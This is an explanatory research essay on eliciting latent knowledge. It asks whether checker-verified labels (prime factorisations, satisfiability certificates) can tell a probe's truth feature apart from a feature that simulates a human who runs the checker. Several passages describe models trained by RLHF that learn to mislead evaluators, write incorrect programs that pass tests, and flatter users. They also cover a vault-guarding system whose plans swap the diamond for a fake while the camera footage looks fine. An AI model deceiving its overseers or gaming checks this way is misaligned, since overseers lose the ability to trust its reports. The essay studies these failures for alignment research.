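# Whether verified labels can separate truth from a simulated human who runs the checker

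## What problem are verified labels meant to solve?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows, including things that people cannot see. Developers mostly train models on human judgment, which fails on hard questions. For some hard questions, though, a mechanical check can confirm an answer that people could not find unaided. For example, few people can tell by looking whether 8,051 is a prime number, but anyone given the factors 83 and 97 can multiply them and see that it is not. Here the multiplication is a *checker*, the pair of factors is the *certificate* that the checker needs, and a "true" or "false" mark based on the checker's result is a *verified label*. Researchers who look for a record of truth inside a model are interested in such labels because the labels do not depend on anyone's opinion of the statement.

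### How a model can know more than its trainers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a fact latent for someone who cannot observe it directly, and they describe two advantages an AI system may have over the person questioning it. First, the system may have access to more information, for example through sensors that people lack. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet stayed latent for them until Johann Galle, who had access to a telescope, saw it in 1846. Second, the system may draw better conclusions from the same data. A drone can stream its laser range-finder readings to an operator who cannot interpret them, while its own software works out the size and distance of every object nearby.

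When a question is about something developers cannot observe directly, they cannot give direct feedback on a model's answer. They can only reward the answer that seems right to them, and the model can then learn to produce what seems right. A model that learns by imitating human text may repeat common misconceptions, and a model that learns from human ratings may make errors that the raters cannot detect. In the usual method of training on ratings, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgments of a model's outputs, fit a second model to predict those judgments, and then adjust the first model to score well with the second.

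In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured the effect on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. After RLHF, they approved 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points more of the answers and 14.3 points more of the programs, but correctness barely changed. The share of wrong outputs they accepted rose by 24.1 points for answers (under a reward fitted to that task) and 18.3 points for programs. The models were small and the evaluators had little time, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to current systems. Even though the evaluators could write test cases and run the code, the model learned to write partly incorrect programs that passed their tests.

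Raters can also prefer a falsehood because it is agreeable. For questions in which the user voices a mistaken belief, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. Choosing the highest-scoring of several candidate answers made the model more likely to agree with the user on those questions and less likely on the rest. Shapira and colleagues contrast this with training in which a unit test or a proof checker supplies the reward. Such a reward favours a wrong answer only if the check is badly specified, whereas a reward learned from preferences can do so because it accurately reflects the raters' bias.

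### Probes and truth-like features

One response is to examine the model's internal state instead of relying on its output. As a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the *activations*. A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents in these numbers, such as its language or whether its tone is angry. A *probe* is a small classifier that detects a feature from the activations. Probes are usually linear, meaning they multiply each number by a weight, add up the results and turn the total into a score.

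A probe for truth is usually trained on many statements labeled "true" or "false". But people supply the labels, and they may get hard questions wrong. The probe may also find something less than truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the notion of truth that researchers have found in pretrained models as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. The majority is a good guide to everyday facts, but not to questions on which most writers are wrong.

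Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed to find truth with no labels at all. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that truth has a logical structure: a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and one of them must be. The method takes a yes-or-no question and writes it out twice, once with each answer: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the activations for both versions. The two differ in an uninteresting respect, since one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", so the method subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version and does the same for the "No" versions. A linear probe then gives each version a score between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the statement is true. Write p⁺ for the score of the "Yes" version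 and p⁻ for the score of the "No" version. Training adjusts the probe to make the following quantity, the *loss*, as small as possible on average over all the questions:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term measures consistency. It is zero when the two scores add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything would also make this term zero. The second term measures confidence, and it is small only when at least one of the two scores is close to zero, so the probe that always answers 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 on every question. The consistency term is still needed, because a probe that scored every statement at zero would have a confidence loss of zero but a consistency loss of 1. A probe that gives 0.95 to "Yes" and 0.05 to "No" has a total loss of only 0.0025.

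The loss rewards a firm verdict on each statement and the opposite verdict on its negation. A feature that is consistent in this way, as truth would be, is a *truth-like feature*, but truth is not the only one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions will also serve. For example, a probe could score the "Yes" version 1 and the "No" version 0 whenever the question contains the letter k, and the other way round when it does not. The scores always sum to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero, although the probe has nothing to do with cats or mammals. The theorem shows that such a probe exists in principle, but not that a linear probe could express it or that training would settle on it. Experiments are needed to find out how often this goes wrong in practice.

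Human belief is a much more plausible rival than the letter k. Someone who is sure that a statement is true is also sure that its negation is false, so a feature that tracks what people believe passes both tests on every question where people hold a firm view. A model trained on human writing is likely to represent such a feature. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) lists human beliefs, political leaning and sentiment among the features that may stand out more in a model than truth does.

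### Why a few trusted labels would help

Label-free search therefore yields candidates, and we need some other way to choose among them. The loss does not even determine whether a high score means "true" or "false". In their tests, Burns and colleagues tried both readings and kept the more accurate one, which requires labels, though they also sketch a way to decide without them. If there are few candidates, as Burns has argued, a small number of trustworthy labels might be enough.

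Canavan and colleagues tried a version of this by training a probe with both the contrast-consistent loss on unlabelled hard questions and an ordinary labelled loss on much easier "larger than" statements. They hoped the label-free part would find the concepts that stand out in the hard questions and the easy labels would exclude the irrelevant ones, but this helped only in part.

Labels on easy statements cannot separate a feature that tracks truth from one that copies human belief, whatever the training method. A label can rule out a feature only if the feature gets that statement wrong, and people are right about easy statements, so both features agree with every label. Useful labels have to cover questions that people get wrong or don't know the answer to, and they have to come from something other than people's opinion. Verified labels appear to meet both conditions.

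### The vault, the camera and the two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report of the Alignment Research Center, gives the standard example of the difficulty. An AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The system contains a *predictor*, a model that takes a camera's past footage and a proposed sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. People review the forecast footage, and the system carries out the actions whose forecasts look good to them. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and some of these would swap the diamond for a fake or interfere with the camera and still produce excellent-looking footage.

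To forecast that footage correctly, the predictor must somehow take the interference into account. In that sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues propose attaching a *reporter*, a part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal state. People would train the reporter on situations simple enough that they can be sure what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly in situations they cannot follow.

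Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. The *direct translator* translates what the predictor has computed into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports whether it lies inside the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the footage and the actions to predict what a person would conclude, and reports that. When a thief walks out with the diamond in full view, both report that it is gone. When the thief leaves a convincing fake, the direct translator still reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is safe.

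Because the training questions are all easy, the two reporters give the same answers and earn the same score throughout training, so the data doesn't favour the direct translator, which is the one people want. Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them and the direct translator does not. Christiano and colleagues remark that labels recording what really happened, in cases where an observer would be fooled, would favour the direct translator. They doubt that any such labels would be enough in the worst case, which is the standard they use. They reject a training method if there is one plausible way for it to fail.

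The scenario carries over to probes with little change. A probe that classifies a model's activations as "true" or "false" is a simple reporter. A feature that tracks what the model takes to be true corresponds to the direct translator, and a feature that tracks human belief corresponds to the human simulator.

The simulated party need not be human. Friedl and colleagues describe an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the training process would mark as correct. In their example, a model learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned to predict the engineer's judgment rather than correctness, and the difference shows only on code whose faults the engineer would miss. Friedl and colleagues prove that this can happen under perfect feedback, not that it will. Their proof assumes that the evaluator would err somewhere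 outside the training data and that the training method has no preference between equally capable systems. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses the older terms, direct translator and human simulator. It tries to overcome the problem by training a language model under evaluators of varying quality, so that the model might later answer as an ideal evaluator would wish.

### Truth and what the model takes to be true

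ELK concerns what a model knows, and a model can be wrong. Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable, given its picture of the world and what it has observed. If a weather-reporting system's wind gauge jams and the system doesn't detect the fault, its answer of "no wind" on a windy day is honest but false. The *truth feature*, which researchers want a probe to find, tracks what the model takes to be true, so it corresponds to honesty and inherits the model's mistakes.

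A verified label, by contrast, records a fact. If a model wrongly takes 8,051 to be prime, the verified label counts against the feature researchers are looking for. Friedl and colleagues prove that the two standards agree when a system is capable enough and has enough information to get the answer right. This suggests using verified labels on questions the model can plausibly answer and tolerating some disagreement. It is also hard to tell which questions a model can answer. Burns and colleagues note that their method requires a model that can judge a statement and actually does so as it reads. Christiano and colleagues think the case for saying that a model knows better is strongest when it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event but denies that the event took place.

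Verified labels can show that people were wrong about a statement, so they can count against a feature that tracks what people believe without tools. But people can run the checker too, and a model might represent what a person would conclude after doing so. Can verified labels still distinguish a feature that tracks those conclusions from one that tracks what the model itself takes to be true?

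## What do checkable answers prove against a feature that copies unaided human belief?

The *unaided-human feature* tracks what a person would believe without any tools. Verified labels are strong evidence against it, and a short calculation shows how strong.

### A statement about factors

The statement "the smallest prime factor of N ends in 3" is true for N = 8,051, whose prime factors are 83 and 97. The checker multiplies the factors to confirm that they give N, then tests whether each is prime. It needs both steps. A checker that only multiplied would accept 1,001 = 13 × 77 and take 13 as the smallest prime factor, but 77 = 7 × 11, so the correct answer is 7. A number has only one prime factorisation, so a list of factors that passes both steps shows whether the statement is true or false.

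Someone who glances at 8,051 may see that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it and take it for a prime. They would then think its smallest prime factor is 8,051 itself, which ends in 1, and wrongly call the statement false. But people can get this one right with a pencil and a few minutes. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls meeting 8,051 in a school contest around 1960, with a five-minute limit and no calculator. Trial division by the primes in order finds the factor 83 on the 23rd attempt, and there is a shortcut: 8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7). Pomerance spent too long looking for the shortcut and missed the problem.

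With a larger N, an unaided person can't work out the answer. RSA-260, a 260-digit product of two primes, is one of a series of challenge numbers that test the security of RSA encryption, which depends on factoring being hard. Eric Lu of Cognition factored it in September 2026. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), the work took about 4,900 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day) and cost an estimated $414,000. *New RSA number factored* gives both factors, each 130 digits long. The smaller ends in 1, so the statement is false for this N. A computer can check the factors almost instantly by multiplying them.

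Developers can create labels without factoring anything. They pick two primes and multiply them, so they already have the certificate. *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search* (O'Donoghue, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to produce practice problems for neural networks that learn to factor.

### How much a label is worth

Suppose a search has found two truth-like features, A and B. One is the truth feature and the other is the unaided-human feature, but we don't know which is which. Each label changes the odds by a simple rule:

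posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that A is the truth feature divided by the probability that B is. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the label if A is the truth feature, divided by its probability if B is. For several labels, the ratios multiply.

Assume that 1 percent of labels are wrong, for example because of recording errors. If A is the truth feature and gives a firm verdict, a label has a 0.99 probability of matching that verdict and a 0.01 probability of contradicting it. Now suppose A matches all of 20 labels on numbers too large to factor by hand, ten of them "true" and ten "false".

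If B outputs 0.5 on every item, as it would for a person who has no idea, it gives each label probability 0.5. The ratio is then 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 per label, or 1.98²⁰ ≈ 860,000 over 20 labels. Someone who began with even odds would end at about 860,000 to 1 in favour of A, and someone who began at 1,000 to 1 against A would end at about 860 to 1 in favour.

B might instead give confident answers, like a person who assumes every number is prime, and get ten items wrong. On each item B gets right, the likelihood ratio of truth to B is 0.99/0.99 = 1, so the odds don't change. On each item B gets wrong, the ratio is 0.99/0.01 = 99. Ten mistakes multiply the odds in favor of truth by 99¹⁰, or about 9 × 10¹⁹. One confident mistake shifts the odds nearly as much as seven items on which B gives both answers equal probability.

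There is an 18 percent chance that at least one of the 20 labels is wrong. A single mismatch would divide A's odds by 99, leaving about 8,700 to 1 in the first case. The multiplication assumes that labels go wrong independently. If a single programming fault could spoil all 20, the figures are too high.

### Choosing among many candidates

Suppose the search returns K candidates, exactly one of which is the truth feature, and each of the others disagrees with it on a random half of the items. Each correct label then eliminates about half of the remaining false candidates, so about K/2ⁿ are left after n labels. Narrowing the candidates to one takes about log₂K labels, and each label beyond that halves the chance that a false candidate remains.

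With 1,024 candidates, log₂K is 10, and 17 labels, seven more than that, reduce the chance that a false candidate survives to less than 1 percent. A million candidates would need about 27 labels.

If 1 percent of labels are wrong, eliminating a candidate after one miss is too strict, because with 17 labels that rule would reject the truth feature about 16 percent of the time. Using 20 labels and allowing one miss works better. The truth feature then survives 98 percent of the time, and the chance that any of the other 1,023 candidates survives is at most about 2 percent.

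A few labels are enough only when the candidates disagree often. A rival that differs from the truth feature on one item in 20 would match all of 20 randomly chosen labels more than a third of the time, and ruling it out with 99 percent probability takes about 90 labels. No number of labels can rule out a rival that agrees with the truth feature on every checkable item, as a simulated person who runs the checker would.

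### When the calculation holds

The figures above depend on four conditions: people cannot guess the answers, both answers occur equally often, the model knows the answers, and the checker is sound.

Random numbers would break the condition about guessing. More than 70 percent of integers are divisible by 2, 3 or 5 (Bernstein, 2006, *Integer factorization*), and people can see this at a glance. If N is even, its smallest prime factor is 2 and the statement is false. If N is odd and divisible by 3, the statement is true. The unaided-human feature and the truth feature agree on such numbers, so the labels do not separate them. Only about five of 20 random numbers would help separate the two features, and the odds would grow by a factor of about 38 at most instead of 860,000. N should therefore be the product of two large primes, and the primes should not be close together, or the shortcut that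 works for 8,051 will work again.

The answer is hard to work out from numbers of this kind, but it is "false" more often than "true". A prime larger than 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and the four endings are about equally common. If N ends in 1, its factors, smaller one first, end in 1 and 1, 3 and 7, 7 and 3, or 9 and 9, so the smaller factor ends in 3 in one case out of four. The share is the same when N ends in 3, 7 or 9. The last digit of N therefore doesn't help a person guess, but a person who knows this arithmetic can put the statement's probability at 0.25. With 5 true statements and 15 false ones, 20 labels would then multiply the odds by about 63,000.

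That is still plenty of evidence, but a more lopsided set of statements would provide much less. If 19 of the 20 statements were false, a feature that answered "false" every time would get only one wrong. The odds against it would be 99 to 1 and would depend entirely on one label, which might itself be wrong. Developers who choose the primes can avoid this by making the smaller one end in 3 half the time.

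Factoring provides certificates for both "yes" and "no" answers. O'Donoghue and colleagues note that it belongs to the classes NP and co-NP. Roughly, NP contains the questions for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly, and co-NP those for which a "no" has one. Many checkable questions have such proofs for only one answer, as far as anyone knows. For example, a list of roads proves that a driver can visit 50 given towns within 1,000 kilometres, but nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that no such route exists. Labels on questions like this would mostly come from cases where the answer is "yes", so a feature that always answers "yes" would match most of them. Adding the negation of each statement would give equal numbers of "true" and "false" labels, but it wouldn't help, because a feature that marks every claim that a route exists as true would also mark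 every claim that none exists as false.

The hardest condition to meet is that the model can work out the answers. The truth feature can beat the unaided-human feature only on questions where the model does better than people. O'Donoghue and colleagues measured how quickly this advantage disappears as factors get larger, using models trained only to factor numbers. These models start from a blank guess at the factors and refine it over many steps. With 16,384 steps, they recovered both factors for 87.6 percent of test numbers when each factor had at most 15 binary digits, for 8.3 percent when the limit was 20, and for none when it was 34.

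At the 15-digit limit, N can reach about a billion and a person might have to try some 3,500 primes, so someone guessing by eye can't find the answers, but the model mostly can. At 20 digits, if such a model is undecided whenever it fails to find the factors, its truth feature will output 0.5 on more than nine items in ten, just as the unaided-human feature does. Twenty labels would then multiply the odds by only about three, and it would take some 240 to match the original 20. At 34 digits, extra labels would not help at all, because the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, had learned roughly how big the factors were, but its accuracy on their later digits fell to near chance, and the statement depends on the last digit.

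Confident mistakes by the model are worse. Suppose A is the truth feature, but the model is firmly wrong on 3 of the 20 items while B still outputs 0.5. Each mismatch that replaces a match divides A's odds by 99, so they fall from 860,000 to about 0.9, which slightly favours B. Raising the assumed error rate to cover the model's mistakes as well as bad labels corrects this. At 15 percent, A's 17 matches and 3 misses multiply its odds by about 220, but a perfect score counts for less, about 40,000 instead of 860,000.

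General language models may do worse than these specialists. A probe reads the activations while the model reads a single statement, which allows far less computation than thousands of refinement steps. The specialist's 87.6 percent fell to 64.6 percent when it had only 1,024 steps. In November 2026 rumours spread that an AI laboratory had found a fast method of factoring, but the Anthropic paper that fed the alarm did not concern RSA, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026). Numbers the size of RSA-260 make poor test items for now because no model is publicly known to factor them unaided.

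One way to find suitable items is to ask the model to factor many numbers and keep those whose answers pass the check. This shows that the model can find the factors when asked, but it may not work them out when it only reads a statement about their last digits, so some of the items may still separate the two features poorly.

Finally, the checker has to be sound, though occasional random errors do little harm. If 10 percent of labels were wrong instead of 1 percent, 20 matches would still multiply the odds by about 127,000. Errors that coincide with people's own mistakes are more serious. Suppose the checker skips the primality test and receives 13 × 77 as the certificate for 1,001. It marks the statement "true", and a person who sees the same product and doesn't notice that 77 is 7 × 11 will agree. If the model has the correct factorization, its truth feature gives "false", and at a 1 percent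 error rate that one mismatch divides the truth feature's odds by 99.

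## Why does a simulated human who runs the checker fit every verified label?

The unaided-human feature doesn't match some verified labels because the person it copies has no tools. The *checking-human feature* copies the same person with the tools. It tracks what that person would conclude after running the checker where one can run, and what they believe unaided everywhere else. Verified labels exist only where a checker can run, so this feature matches all of them, and the labels give no reason to prefer the truth feature.

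### What the feature tracks

*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* contains a formula for the answer of an idealised person:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Here q is the question, ω is what the person observes, s is a possible state of the world, and O(s) is what the person would observe in that state. The person works out how probable each state is, given the observations, and uses those probabilities to answer q. For the unaided-human feature, ω contains only what the question supplies, such as a number N. The checking-human feature uses the same person and the same reasoning, but ω also contains the checker's verdict whenever the checker can settle the question.

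Taken literally, the formula describes a perfect reasoner who could factor any number without help. For arithmetic, we have to picture someone with ordinary limits, who can follow a check but can't find the factors of a nine-digit number.

The simulated human needs the certificate as well as the checker. Take N = 201,971,023, the product of the primes 10,093 and 20,011, so the statement "the smallest prime factor of N ends in 3" is true. Someone who has a checker but no factors to put into it does little better than someone with no tools, and verified labels would soon rule out a feature that copied that person. The checking-human feature copies a person who has both the checker and the factors.

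The model doesn't see the checker's verdict when it reads the statement, so it has to predict the verdict, which takes little extra knowledge. A model that has worked out the factors can predict that the checker would accept them and that the person would then believe the statement. If the model gets the factors wrong and computes that the smallest ends in 1, it will predict that the checker confirms this, and both features will be wrong together.

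Christiano and colleagues found the same rival in their vault scenario when they considered taking labels from a trusted person who operates the vault's machinery and tries to fool an observer. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. The observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and believes the diamond is safe. The operator knows it isn't, so the operator's labels count against a reporter that simulates this observer. They don't count against a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all hundred weaknesses and finds number 9. That reporter goes wrong only when the predictor itself misses the tampering, and then the direct translator goes wrong too, so no training example favours the direct translator over it.

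### The argument for a tie

Three premises produce the tie:

1. A verified label exists only where someone can run the checker.
2. Where the checker can run, the person accepts its verdict.
3. The checker is sound, meaning that its verdicts are true.

If labels exist only where the checker can run, and the person accepts its verdicts, then the checking-human feature matches every label whose verdict the model predicts correctly. If the verdicts are also true, the truth feature matches every label whose answer the model knows. Where the model doesn't know the answer, it also mispredicts the verdict, so both features get the label wrong.

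With 1 percent of labels wrong, as before, the likelihood ratio between the two features is 0.99/0.99 = 1 for each label they both match and 0.01/0.01 = 1 for each label they both miss. Someone who began at 1,000 to 1 against the truth feature would therefore have the same odds after a million labels. Only something other than the labels, such as a reason to expect the simpler feature, could change those odds.

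Friedl and colleagues use much the same argument to prove their result about perfect feedback. If the evaluator never errs in training, a system that gives the most probable answer always earns the same reward there as one that gives the evaluator's answer. Their proof is about systems trained to answer questions, and choosing between two existing features is a simpler case of it.

It is reasonable to require that someone can run the checker, because making a verified label means running it. Developers who choose two primes and multiply them know the factors before anyone else does, but they could share them. The requirement also holds for labels that arrive late. On Thursday nobody can check a forecast for Friday, but by Friday evening anyone can look at the weather, and the simulated person is someone who has looked.

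### People who misread or distrust the checker

The premise that the person accepts the verdict is weaker, since people make slips. Suppose the person misreads one result in 50, at random. The model can't predict which ones, so the simulated-human feature gives the checker's verdict a probability of 0.98 instead of 1. Each label then has a probability of 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.01 ≈ 0.970, compared with 0.99 under a truth feature that is certain. The likelihood ratio in favor of the truth feature is about 1.02 per label, which compounds to about 1.5 over 20 labels and 3,000 over 400.

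That would be good evidence if a probe's scores were accurate to within a percent or two and the model's confidence were higher for the factors than for the person's reading. But it would count only against a careless person. Someone who reads each result twice, with independent errors, would misread about one result in 2,500, so 400 labels would multiply the odds against that person by only 1.2.

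Consistent misreading is easier to detect. A person confused by negations might see the checker reject "N is prime" and conclude that "N is not prime" is false too. The feature that copies this person would predict the wrong label for every negated statement, and each confident error would divide its odds by 99.

Distrusting the checker has the same effect. Friedl and colleagues describe a football referee who believes that his linesmen have taken bribes. Their reports are always correct, but he discounts them and disallows a good goal. A person who treated the checker this way would keep their unaided beliefs. Verified labels would rule out the feature that copied those beliefs, for the same reasons they rule out the unaided-human feature.

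The premise is false of some people, and the labels eliminate the features that copy them. But they leave the feature that copies a careful person who trusts the checker. A model could easily have learned about such a person, since developers who train on verified labels trust the checker themselves.

### Checks that confirm only one answer

Many checks, like the one for a route through 50 towns, can confirm only one of the possible answers. Another example is checking whether a logical formula is *satisfiable*, meaning that some choice of "true" and "false" for its variables makes the whole formula true. The formula (a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c) is satisfiable because all three parts hold when a and c are true and b is false. Anyone can confirm this in a few seconds. This choice of values is the certificate that proves the formula is satisfiable.

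To prove a formula unsatisfiable, a person has to exclude every choice. Two variables allow four choices, but 300 variables allow 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Some unsatisfiable formulas have a short proof anyway, but nobody knows a method that supplies one for all of them. Developers can therefore label a formula "satisfiable" whenever they have a satisfying choice, but they can label only some of the unsatisfiable ones.

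When either kind of proof exists, the person sees it and reaches the right conclusion, so the simulated-human feature matches the truth feature. When neither exists, the two can differ. A model might establish by a long calculation that a formula is unsatisfiable, while a person with nothing to check stays undecided. Another person might assume that a formula is unsatisfiable because nobody has found a satisfying assignment, and would be wrong about every satisfiable formula that nobody has solved. In both cases, the person differs from the truth feature only on formulas that have no labels.

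Developers can get more "unsatisfiable" labels by hiding a small contradiction in a large formula. For example, no values of a and b satisfy (a or b) and (a or not b) and (not a or b) and (not a or not b). The location of these four parts is a short certificate that the whole formula is unsatisfiable. These labels help rule out a feature that always answers "satisfiable", but not one that simulates a human running the checker, because a person who knows where to look will also see the contradiction.

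### Checker errors favour the simulated person

The checking-human feature matches the labels whether or not the checker is sound, so checker errors can only worsen the truth feature's fit.

Suppose developers have 400 labels and the checker is wrong on 4 of them. The model knows all the answers and can also predict the checker's mistakes. The truth feature matches 396 labels, and the checking-human feature matches all 400. If we assume that 1 percent of labels are wrong, each of the 4 mismatches divides the odds for the truth feature by 99, and the other 396 labels leave the odds unchanged. Together, the 4 mismatches shift the odds towards the checking-human feature by a factor of 99⁴, or about 96 million.

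The truth feature disagrees with four of the 400 labels, exactly as many as the assumed error rate of 1 percent predicts, but the simulator is favored because it fits all 400. Even at an assumed error rate of 15 percent, the simulator is favored by a factor of about 1,000. If the checker goes on failing at the same rate, more labels make things worse, because at the assumed rate of 1 percent every further hundred multiplies the simulator's odds by another 99.

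The calculation applies only to mistakes that the model can predict. A model that has learned that the checker skips the primality test can predict that the checker will accept 13 × 77 as the prime factorization of 1,001. But the model can't predict a random hardware fault, so it predicts that the person will reach the true answer. Both features then get the label wrong, and the ratio is 1. The same holds if the checker gives the right verdict and someone records it wrongly. If the model could predict only two of the four mistakes, the factor would be 99², or 9,801.

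Friedl and colleagues make the same distinction between noisy and learnable mistakes. They define an evaluator's mistakes as learnable if, on some question, the best guess about what the evaluator will answer differs from the best guess about what is true. They prove that every system that performs optimally in training under such an evaluator simulates the evaluator, whereas with perfect feedback a simulator is only one possible result.

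Learnable faults are common in automatic software checks. For example, the tests in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, sometimes reject correct programs and sometimes pass incomplete ones. In July 2026, OpenAI's audit *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. That figure counts flawed tasks, including those with unclear instructions, so the share of wrong verdicts may be much smaller.

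### How much error is tolerable

In an appendix to their report, Christiano and colleagues consider such errors a lesser obstacle than the tie, partly because training could produce the human simulator even with perfect data. They argue that if some other consideration favoured the honest reporter, it would also outweigh a small number of errors.

Suppose we had independent grounds for odds of a billion to one in favour of the truth feature over the simulator. Each predictable checker error would cut those odds by a factor of about 100, so four errors would leave the truth feature ahead at about 10 to 1, and a fifth would put the simulator ahead at about 10 to 1. Without such grounds, a single predictable error is enough to favour the simulator.

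The appendix contains several ways to reduce the damage. One is to penalise an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than an alternative. According to a comment on *A problem and three ideas*, if developers also act on doubtful comparisons, the policy that predicts human answers will beat the one that gives real answers wherever the labels are wrong. For verified labels, this means dropping any item on which the checker's verdict is open to dispute.

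Developers could also train an AI critic to point out how a judgment might be mistaken, so that the person withholds judgment in doubtful cases. Christiano and colleagues think that people could reach an error rate of one in a billion this way on the cases they do judge. Such a low rate may be necessary, because the tolerable rate falls as the number of training examples grows. If 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is acceptable, but a billion examples would require far more care. Choosing between two existing features takes much less data than training a reporter, so developers could inspect every label closely.

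True-or-false labels avoid one source of error because they leave no choice of wording. In the discussion of *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, a contributor notes that a correct answer in words can take many forms, and a system has to pick the form a person would use. This gives a policy that predicts people an advantage even if every label is accurate.

Christiano and colleagues also suggest finding the few examples that push training towards the human simulator, then removing them or relabelling them more carefully. This suits verified labels particularly well, because developers with two candidate features can find those examples by looking for items on which the features disagree. Among the 400 labels, these are the checker's four mistakes, which developers could examine by hand. If the checker proved wrong on all four, they would know that the feature that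 had agreed with it was the simulator. The errors would then help identify the truth feature, but the corrected labels come from a better check, and another simulated human could run that check too.

### Where the features disagree

The table shows the verdicts of the three features on four kinds of question. It assumes that the model knows the answer and that the checker is sound and trusted by the person. The vault questions are about a forecast, so nobody can see the outcome before deciding whether to carry out the plan.

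| Question | Verified label | Truth feature | Unaided-human feature | Checking-human feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-checkable: "The smallest prime factor of 33 ends in 3" | true | true | true | true |
| Machine-checkable: "The smallest prime factor of 201,971,023 ends in 3" | true | true | undecided or a guess | true |
| Uncheckable: "The diamond will be in the vault", after a complicated but harmless plan | none | true | true | true |
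| Uncheckable and misleading: "The diamond will be in the vault", after a plan that swaps it for a convincing fake | none | false | true | true |

The verified labels in the machine-checkable row rule out the unaided-human feature. The truth feature and the checking-human feature disagree only in the last row, which has no label. That row matters most to anyone who relies on the system, because the footage there looks fine but the diamond is gone.

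If the person has no opinion on an uncheckable question, such as one about a large formula with no known proof, both human features score near 0.5, while the truth feature may score near 0 or 1. The features then disagree, but again on a question with no verified label.

### Is truth more than what ideal checking would establish?

Some philosophers would question the distinction between truth and the result of a perfect check. Hilary Putnam, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), held that a statement is true if people would be justified in accepting it under ideal conditions for finding out. Michael Dummett argued that we cannot make sense of a truth that nobody could recognise even in principle. If they are right, it may seem that a person who accepts a sound checker's verdict already has the truth, leaving nothing more for a truth feature to track.

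Everyone can accept that truth and ideal checking agree for factoring, because a finite calculation settles any statement about the factors of a given number. The vault is different because the checking-human feature depends on the checks people can actually carry out, which are far from ideal. The person has only the footage, which shows a diamond. A jeweller who examined the stone itself would find that it was a fake. On Putnam's theory, the statement that the diamond is in the vault is therefore false, which matches the truth feature's value.

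The case is harder if no check could ever succeed. Suppose the building burns down before anyone examines the stone, and no trace of the swap survives. A realist says that the diamond either was in the vault at midnight or was not. Dummett would hesitate to say so if no possible evidence could settle the matter. But Christiano and colleagues don't need a case like this. In their scenario the predictor has to take the theft into account to forecast the footage, so it has evidence of the theft. The people asking can't get that evidence, but it is available in principle.

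The logician Frederic Fitch took this point further in 1963. The statement "the diamond is a fake and nobody will ever know it" could be true, but nobody could verify it, because anyone who verified the first half would make the second half false. Dummett responded by restricting his principle to basic statements, which exclude combinations of this kind. That may save the principle, but it doesn't help the objection, because "the diamond is a fake" is a basic statement and an ideal check would confirm it.

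The two features also track different estimates by the model, one of where the diamond is and the other of what a person will conclude. These estimates differ whenever the model expects the person to be mistaken. A realist and someone who identifies truth with ideal verification can both accept this distinction, because it doesn't depend on a theory of truth.

The objection has some force where the question is unclear. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that builds a strawberry from scratch and puts it on a plate. Whether the object is really a strawberry may depend only on what people would decide to call it after learning how it was made. They contrast this with a chair that someone removes at 7:05 and replaces with an identical one. The new chair may look the same in every respect, but it would be plainly wrong to say that it had been there the whole time. They judge a method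 for eliciting knowledge only by cases as clear as the chair, and the swapped diamond is one of them.

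## Would a stronger or hidden check break the tie?

The checking-human feature simulates a person with particular tools. If developers take labels from a better tool, some will differ from that person's answers, which breaks the tie with the truth feature. ELK researchers have proposed several sources of such labels. Arithmetic is the simplest case for seeing how much a better tool helps.

### Two tests for primes

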